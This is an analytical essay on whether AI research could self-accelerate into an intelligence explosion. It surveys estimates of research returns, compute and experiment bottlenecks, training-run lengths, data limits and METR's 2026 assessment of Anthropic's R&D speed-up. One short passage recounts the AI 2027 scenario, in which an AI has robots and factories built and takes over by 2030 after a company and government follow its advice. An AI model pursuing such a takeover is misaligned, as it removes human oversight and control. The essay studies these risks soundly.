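If a company needs three months to produce each new model, efficiency can double every two weeks only if each model is about 90 times as efficient as the last. If each model is only twice as efficient as the last, the doubling time can't be shorter than the three months needed to produce it. The longer training takes, the more each new model would have to improve on the last to keep efficiency doubling every two weeks.

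Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. At first progress is exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential, so doubling times shrink. They stop shrinking when the rounds can't get any shorter and each still brings the same percentage gain. Growth is then exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally it levels off as the software approaches a limit, which may be below the best possible intelligence if training data runs short or neural networks are not the best design.

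The higher speed could be dangerous even if it never increased again. If AI made research a steady ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. But a measure that becomes infinite can be harmless, depending on what it measures. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, while its accuracy only reaches 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon could likewise become infinite once a system does a limited range of tasks perfectly.

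### What is a three-month lead worth?

Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and follow the same path, but one is three months behind. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is 2^(3/4.5), or about 1.6, times as efficient as the other company's. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is 6.5 doublings ahead, so its software is about 90 times as efficient. The second company would then need about 90 times as many chips to match the leader.

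The factor of 90 is based on two-week doublings lasting the whole three months. In the table's accelerating series, two-week doublings have only just begun by the ninth doubling, when the leader's software is about 14 times as efficient as its rival's. A rival could close the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods or hiring its staff.

Lifland suggests in the AXRP interview that even a two-month lead might grow by itself. Chips would be worth much more to the company with the better AI, so it might be able to buy them from its competitors. It could also use its AI to lobby the government. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. According to Chan and colleagues, a state that expected to fall hopelessly behind might threaten or attack the leader before that happened.

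These factors describe software efficiency, not power, since the leader doesn't gain 90 times as many laboratories or soldiers. Even in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives in December 2027, the AI spends two years having robots and factories built before it takes over in 2030. But Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, because by then the company and much of the government are following the AI's advice.

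## Are the returns to AI research high enough?

If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate only if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. Published estimates of r run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of their uncertainty ranges include 1, so the evidence so far doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

Pessimism about r starts with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady pace. They found that it takes far more than it used to in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. In their best-known example, Moore's law, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density every two years.

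The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this finding in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that growth tends to slow down when each improvement takes more research than the last. He says anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth needs strong evidence that AI would be an exception, and he thinks nobody has provided it.

That is a fair reply to Good, who left out diminishing returns. But ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1, as happened with chips. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about one third. Research got harder in both cases, but r was above 1 only for chips, so Thorstad's argument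 can't succeed without figures for AI software.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is a simple ratio:

r = doublings of efficiency per year / doublings of research effort per year

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, which is 1.4 doublings of efficiency a year. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.2 doublings. Dividing 1.4 by 1.2 gives an r of about 1.2.

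Both numbers are hard to measure. Little is public about the training compute of models released since 2024, so recent estimates of efficiency gains vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of the yearly gain: threefold for pretraining, and 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole development process. If research effort triples every year, these imply an r of 1, 1.1 and 2.1, respectively.

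It is even less clear whose research to count. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that language models use residual connections, links that let information skip a layer of the network, and that this idea owes a lot to work on computer vision. A count of language researchers misses that contribution. A count of OpenAI's staff misses academia, and a count of all AI researchers includes many whose work never affected language models. Growth figures that Ho and Whitfill use, and others that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects, show how much this choice matters:

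| What counts as research effort | Growth per year | r if efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | about 2.3-fold | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power, weighted by spending | about 3.2-fold | 0.96 |
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | about 23% | about 5 |

The ratio also assumes steady growth, which looks doubtful because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that ECI scores have risen faster since April 2024. An average over the whole period may therefore be inaccurate for both the years before that date and the years since.

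Ho and Whitfill's main estimates measure effort by the number of papers published in a field. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) uses better data for chess, because the ratings of chess programs provide a record over time instead of a single average growth rate. In Forethought's report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared several fields and then adjusted the results by judgement.

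| Source | Field | Method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Ratings of chess programs over time | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several kinds of algorithm | Growth in efficiency against growth in researchers, then adjusted | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Range based on earlier estimates | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
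| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Growth in efficiency against number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Growth in efficiency against number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Growth in efficiency, mostly in running models, against growth in staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and Forethought's is a best guess. The lowest central estimate is for computer chess, which has the best data, but chess programs have little in common with language models. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is the only one whose whole range lies above 1. When they measure research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of by papers, their inputs give the 0.96 in the previous table, which is half their other estimate.

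Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 also depends heavily on adjustments. They start from central estimates such as 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. They then allow up to a doubling for improvements on top of better training, such as later fine-tuning and faster running, and plausibly another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Finally, they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case without new chips, which is the relevant case for a software intelligence explosion. A value of 1 is well inside that range.

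### Two conditions instead of one

These estimates describe a loop in which AI does all the research. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, studies what happens while people still do part of it. His model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI progress affects these tasks in two ways. Better *efficiency* means that the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already handle. Better *capability* means that AI can handle a larger share of the tasks. This use of "capability" is unusual, because if a model that could already program starts to write better code, Tadepalli counts that as efficiency.

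Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion because people become the bottleneck. Tadepalli's central figure for how easily one task can substitute for another is an elasticity of 0.61. At that value, a laboratory that has automated half its tasks can raise its research output at most about sixfold, however much AI labour it has. If it has automated 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. An explosion can therefore continue only if the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking.

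Greater capability alone can't keep progress from slowing either. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and its chips supply as much labour as another 1,000. Automating more tasks lets the company put that labour to better use, but the total never exceeds the work of 2,000 researchers. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both exceed 1, and the smaller return determines how strongly it accelerates.

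His central estimate for efficiency is 1.07. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. At these rates, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that the next doubling requires.

The 2.5-fold figure combines four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It implies that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, openly available models became about 3.2 times as efficient to run each year, judged by a test of graduate-level science. The other half is split equally among training efficiency in language models (2.7-fold a year), training efficiency in image recognition (2.5-fold), and a study that counts only improvements that work equally well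 at every scale (about 9% a year). Other reasonable choices would change the return to 0.92, if all four estimates had equal weight, or to about 1.26, if we left out the 9% estimate.

For capability, Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45. He starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon but no longer ones. He estimates how much work this automates from how working time in METR's test suite is split between short and long tasks. This split implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

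Three doublings, which would take about 13 months at the recent pace, would automate about 93% of the remaining work. But the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last for months. Fitting the pattern to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the 60% to about 30% and the return from 3.45 to about 1.4, so capability still passes the test, but by a much smaller margin.

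To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of these simulations and the capability return in 85%. The 49% in which both exceeded 1 are the simulations that explode.

The 49% is the share of input combinations that lead to an explosion, not the probability of one, and Tadepalli chose the ranges and weights. With equal weights on the four efficiency estimates, fewer than half of the combinations would lead to an explosion. The result is close to 50% largely because the central efficiency estimate is close to 1. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which could make an explosion harder, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make one easier. It also doesn't cover full automation, because it assumes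 people always keep some share of the tasks.

Tadepalli's more useful result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explode, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

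### How much would a better model have to help?

For partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much a slightly better model would have to help researchers for the self-improvement loop to sustain its own acceleration, and compare this with how much models have helped so far.

They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1. In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its ECI score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort, or the next doubling will take longer. A gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its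 research 15% more productive.

The comparison with actual experience starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies from that time didn't conclusively show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

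Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. The estimate also describes only people's work, and research depends on compute as well, so total research output will have risen by less. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9%, which strengthens the conclusion that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over this period.

But the 9% is an average, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. A model has to be fairly good before it helps a researcher, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

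The threshold isn't fixed either, because it depends on r. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, a point would have to add only about 8%, slightly less than the estimated 9%. If r is 0.83, the figure from chess, a point would have to add more than 18%. The assumption that r is 1 may already be out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't keeping up, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

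Below 15%, AI can still speed up research, but not enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips, both of which AI companies are adding.

### Did software improve because computing power grew?

All these estimates come from years when AI companies were rapidly acquiring chips. If some software improvements worked only because training runs kept getting larger, past progress overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

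Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the results to the largest training runs. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. The remaining innovations contributed a factor of only about 2.6, which is the source of the 9% a year in Tadepalli's average.

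An r based on the 2.6 alone would be about 0.1, but that is too pessimistic. A company that stopped buying chips would still have its existing chips and could keep looking for improvements that work at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from the same research that pretraining efficiency improves about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Dividing these growth rates by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of about 0.5 at small scale and 1.1 at the largest.

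Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how fixed compute could stop progress. Suppose a model's capability is its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but algorithmic quality above the amount of compute has no effect. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips.

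But researchers may have found improvements that work at large scale because they were looking for them. A company that expects ten times as many chips next year has little reason to work on methods for small training runs. If new chips stopped arriving, AI researchers could concentrate on getting more out of the existing ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. No leading company has had to try this, so it is unknown whether it would work as well.

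A fixed chip stock also limits experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute makes up two thirds of research input and stops growing, each of their estimates of r falls to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results from two models of how easily labour can replace compute.

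### Errors in the other direction

Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after pretraining, so they are too low. An estimate based on pretraining loss, for example, would miss almost all of the 22-point ECI gain from GPT-4o to o3. Forethought cites an analysis which found that a single improvement to fine-tuning, prompting or the software around a model often helped as much in a particular field as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally about a hundredfold. Tadepalli partly avoids this problem by comparing the running costs of finished models.

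Measuring research effort by counting papers or their authors can make estimates of r too high or too low. If researchers in neighbouring fields contributed to progress but their numbers grew more slowly than those counted, leaving them out overstates the growth in effort and understates r. Ho and Whitfill think this may have happened, because academia has grown more slowly than AI companies. If the neighbouring fields grew faster, leaving them out overstates r. A count of authors also treats everyone as equally productive, although the average newcomer to a fast-growing field may contribute less than the people who started it.

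Another mismatch is that most estimates of r are based on how efficiently models can be trained, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research effort improves training and running efficiency at similar rates.

The largest extrapolation is from past experience to an intelligence explosion. Economists developed the growth equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by a thousand or more, perhaps within months. An r of 1.2 measured over a decade of steady growth may be a poor guide to what happens after such a jump.

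We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from steady-growth data, so even a perfect measurement of r wouldn't be enough to work out how fast an explosion would be. Chan and colleagues get nine doublings in 17 months using a λ of 1.40, which comes from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, but Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic.

To separate λ from β, researchers would have to see how progress responds when research effort suddenly changes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' results. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI agents instead.

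## What could slow or stop the loop?

Even if the returns to AI research are high enough, AI researchers may have to wait for things they can't produce by thinking. Experiments need chips, new models take months to train, people may have to do part of the work, and models need data to learn from. A shortage matters less if the researchers can find a substitute.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no new chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

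In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines how much such a workforce could achieve, using the constant-elasticity formula that economists apply to labour and machinery. With equal weights, and with today's compute, labour and research speed all equal to 1, the formula is

research speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

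Here ρ (rho) expresses the elasticity of substitution as ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, ρ is zero and extra labour always helps. Below 1, ρ is negative and research speed has a ceiling.

Suppose ρ is −0.2, compute stays at 1 and labour rises to 1,000. Since 1,000^(−0.2) is about 0.25, the sum in brackets is 0.5 + 0.125, or about 0.63. Raising this to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives a research speed of about 10 times today's. Adding more labour shrinks the second term towards zero, but the first stays at 0.5, so research can never go faster than 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed. If ρ is −1, the limit is 0.5^(−1), or only twice today's speed.

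| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

If training efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, doubling every two weeks would require research about ten times as fast as today's. If ρ is below about −0.3, the ceiling on research speedup is under tenfold, and no number of AI researchers could reach that speed with a fixed supply of chips. Even with a higher ceiling, efficiency might not double every two weeks, because ideas keep getting harder to find after research has stopped speeding up.

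According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Davidson considers these estimates a poor guide to AI research because they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, not thousands, and because they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

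Estimates that cover longer periods also give higher values of ρ, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, or improve the software around a model, and only one of these has to work. Davidson therefore thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

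Nobody has tested the formula with a thousand times the labour, so the true ceiling could be lower than the formula implies as well as higher. Davidson bases his own view of the ceiling on thinking through what abundant AI labour could do and on talking to AI researchers, none of whom has worked in a laboratory with that much labour.

### Do experiments get cheaper too?

Davidson's more fundamental reply is that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. When researchers and experiments both double, research effort doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears, and the loop again accelerates if r is above 1.

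Experiments may need to be close in size to the largest models to be useful. If each one takes 1% of a company's chips, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its software is. Better software makes both the largest models and the experiments more capable, so it doesn't change how many experiments the company can run near that scale.

Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. Yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down, which is good evidence against a strict bottleneck. It isn't decisive, because AI companies were also hiring rapidly and some software improvements worked only because training runs kept growing. Small experiments can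 also mislead. For example, a lab that tested the transformer only in small runs could have underrated it.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly and got two conflicting results, one matching each side of this dispute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to wages. When compute's relative price halves, a company uses twice as much compute per employee if the elasticity is 1, and more than twice as much if it is higher.

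| What researchers are assumed to need | Estimated elasticity | Standard error | When a software explosion is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments of any size | 2.58 | 0.34 | If r is above 1 |
| Experiments near the size of the frontier model | −0.10 | 0.18 | Only if ideas get easier to find |

An elasticity of 2.58 means that when the relative price of compute halves, a company uses about six times as much of it per employee, so compute and labour would replace each other easily. In the other calculation, Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by training compute to get the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, but companies kept paying for them instead of replacing them with staff.

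The elasticity estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value this model allows. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments. Progress on fixed chips could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers alone could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

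The first result is based on better data. But there is also a reason to prefer the second, because accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first calculation were correct.

Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, although the two figures may divide research from training differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

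Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. As a cheap first step, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Training runs that last for months

Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If efficiency doubled every two weeks, the methods behind such a run would be more than six doublings out of date when it ended.

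Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A longer run performs more computation, but it commits the developer to the methods and chips available at the start. Beyond a certain length, the developer would get a better model by starting later with improved methods and chips. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months, assuming that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation. If current trends continue, training runs will reach the limit around 2027.

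The faster efficiency improves, the sooner a long training run is overtaken by a shorter one started later with better methods. If efficiency doubled every two weeks, a run longer than about three weeks would make no sense, so developers would have a strong reason to shorten their runs during an explosion. A three-week run uses only about a quarter of the compute of a three-month run on the same chips, so it would take about two doublings of efficiency to make up the difference.

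In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how much the need to shorten training runs would slow the acceleration. Suppose software has to double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. To keep training from falling behind, the company also has to halve the length of its runs, which takes one more doubling. Progress then becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so it still accelerates, but more gradually.

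The effect is larger when progress accelerates quickly. In Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months, and progress becomes twice as fast after about 2.6 doublings. If shortening training requires one more doubling, raising that figure to about 3.6, the nine doublings take about 21 months, and the ninth takes about four weeks instead of 2.3.

This calculation assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually. Davidson also simulated what happens if full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes a long time. The simulations begin with software doubling every two to six weeks, and where models need retraining, half of the compute goes to that. The table gives the months until the equations reach infinity:

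| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes more than three times as long, but it still happens in all of these cases. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or developers find large improvements that don't require retraining.

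Developers can improve a model without repeating its pretraining by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools, or making it cheaper to run. Much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from training after pretraining. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far repeated improvements of this kind can go. If these improvements run out after a few rounds, developers have to pretrain a new model before they can continue.

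### Work that still needs people

If people have to do a tenth of the work in a research project and AI does the rest instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast. The limit may be higher if people can move to the work that remains. Tadepalli calculates it for a laboratory with a fixed number of human researchers and unlimited AI labour:

maximum research output = (share of tasks people still do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

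where output starts at 1 and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of zero, the laboratory needs every task in a fixed proportion. If AI takes over nine tenths of the tasks, all the people can work on the last tenth, and the laboratory gets ten times as much of it done. If tasks can partly replace one another, the laboratory can also do more of the automated work and less of the rest, which raises the limit considerably.

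| Share of tasks automated | Maximum output if σ = 0 | Maximum output if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 95% | 20 times | about 2,200 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

These limits rise as automation spreads. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the METR time horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. At that rate, the limit rises 2.5-fold about every four months, even at an elasticity of zero. At 30%, it rises only 1.4-fold. So the work left for people need not stop the loop if it keeps shrinking fast enough and AI becomes efficient enough to supply the extra labour.

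The loop could slow or stop if the last tasks are the hardest to automate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI systems now generally beat people on optimisation problems in AI research, even when the people get 8 to 40 hours, but fail most of the complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow progress.

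If AI can improve some parts of its development much more than others, progress could accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if training has two stages that cost the same and AI cuts the cost of only one by a factor of a hundred, the total cost falls by only about half. A component can also run out of room for improvement. A program that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

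However, a company doesn't always have to automate a task the way people do it. Davidson suggests that AI systems with poor research judgement could partly make up for it with constant testing and very long deliberation. That would use a lot of compute, but it might be enough for the project to keep making progress.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

Even with no people left in the loop, some steps have to follow others. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, learn from the results and choose again. Trammell considers whether a company with enough chips could instead try every possible model and keep the best, but there are too many models. If each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need vastly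 longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Some computations in each experiment also have to wait for earlier ones. In training, for instance, a model makes a set of predictions, the training program adjusts it, and the adjusted model makes the next set. If a run needs 100,000 such steps and each takes one second, it lasts about 28 hours. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening a single run requires faster chips or a method that needs fewer steps.

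The other difficulty is coordinating the researchers so that they don't repeat one another's work. Trammell expects that switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But if the number of AI copies kept growing rapidly, it could eventually exceed the new limit too.

Past growth rates reveal little about where that limit lies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. An estimate of r from those years can therefore be accurate for that period but too optimistic for a workforce that grows a thousandfold. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied the limit, and doesn't claim it would necessarily delay an explosion.

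### Data that models can make, and data they can't

Developers have relied heavily on text from the internet to train language models. Chan and colleagues report that the supply is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028.

In mathematics and programming, models can produce much of their own training data, because a program can check their attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Much of AI research suits this approach too, but in biology a model may have to wait for cells to grow.

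In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that the amount of data is the smallest problem, because better software achieves the same performance with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse data across experiments. Data quality is a bigger concern. Developers can raise it to the level of human experts fairly easily by removing bad text or paying experts for good examples. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Above that level, AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time.

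Past progress could be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. Patel and Han found in small experiments that better data had improved pretraining efficiency much more than better model designs had. If many of those gains came from making better use of what people had already written, researchers can't repeat them once the models surpass people. Davidson accepts that existing forecasts, including Davidson's own, would then be too aggressive.

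Training data will also be scarce for new inventions. Language models learn from at least 100,000 times as many words as a person ever processes, including millions of articles, tutorials and programs about the transformer. If language models doing AI research invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. They may be worse at using their own invention than the method it replaced until they have generated enough examples to learn from. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

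Davidson thinks these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If one step would have taken four months and the next one month, making each take 50% longer means they take six months and six weeks, so the second is still faster. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

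The conclusion depends on the penalty staying about the same. The penalty could grow if results become harder to check as models surpass people, or if each new method has less in common with what people have written about. In Davidson's example, a second step that took six times as long as expected would last six months, and progress would no longer accelerate. A commenter on the essay suggests that real acceleration may be difficult or impossible until AI systems can learn from about as little data as people do, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field.

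Outside AI research, models would still have to learn thousands of jobs for which developers have little data. Davidson expects an explosion to produce a learning method that needs no more data than the human brain and works far beyond the tasks on which AI systems developed it. AlphaZero's training method, for example, works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI system could learn from more than 300 years of experience per occupation. From this, Davidson guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

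Even a very efficient learner needs some data, however, and a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment prevents relapse for five years has to wait five years. Many companies would also refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors. Davidson replies that a developer could pay very well for the records, or train a separate model that only the company may use. A separate model would protect the company's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if developers could combine data from many firms.

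## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them, so some acceleration should be measurable by now if the self-improvement argument is right. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond benchmark scores and the companies' own statements. Then, within a month, an independent evaluator published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI and Anthropic released their records of pretraining loss.

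### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and data on how employees used AI. Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), adds that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

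METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff involved hold this view, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times (Zinner, 2026, *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*).

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Bot Mutiny lists the results of several calculations:

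| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Central estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year brings about as much progress as two did before. The figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

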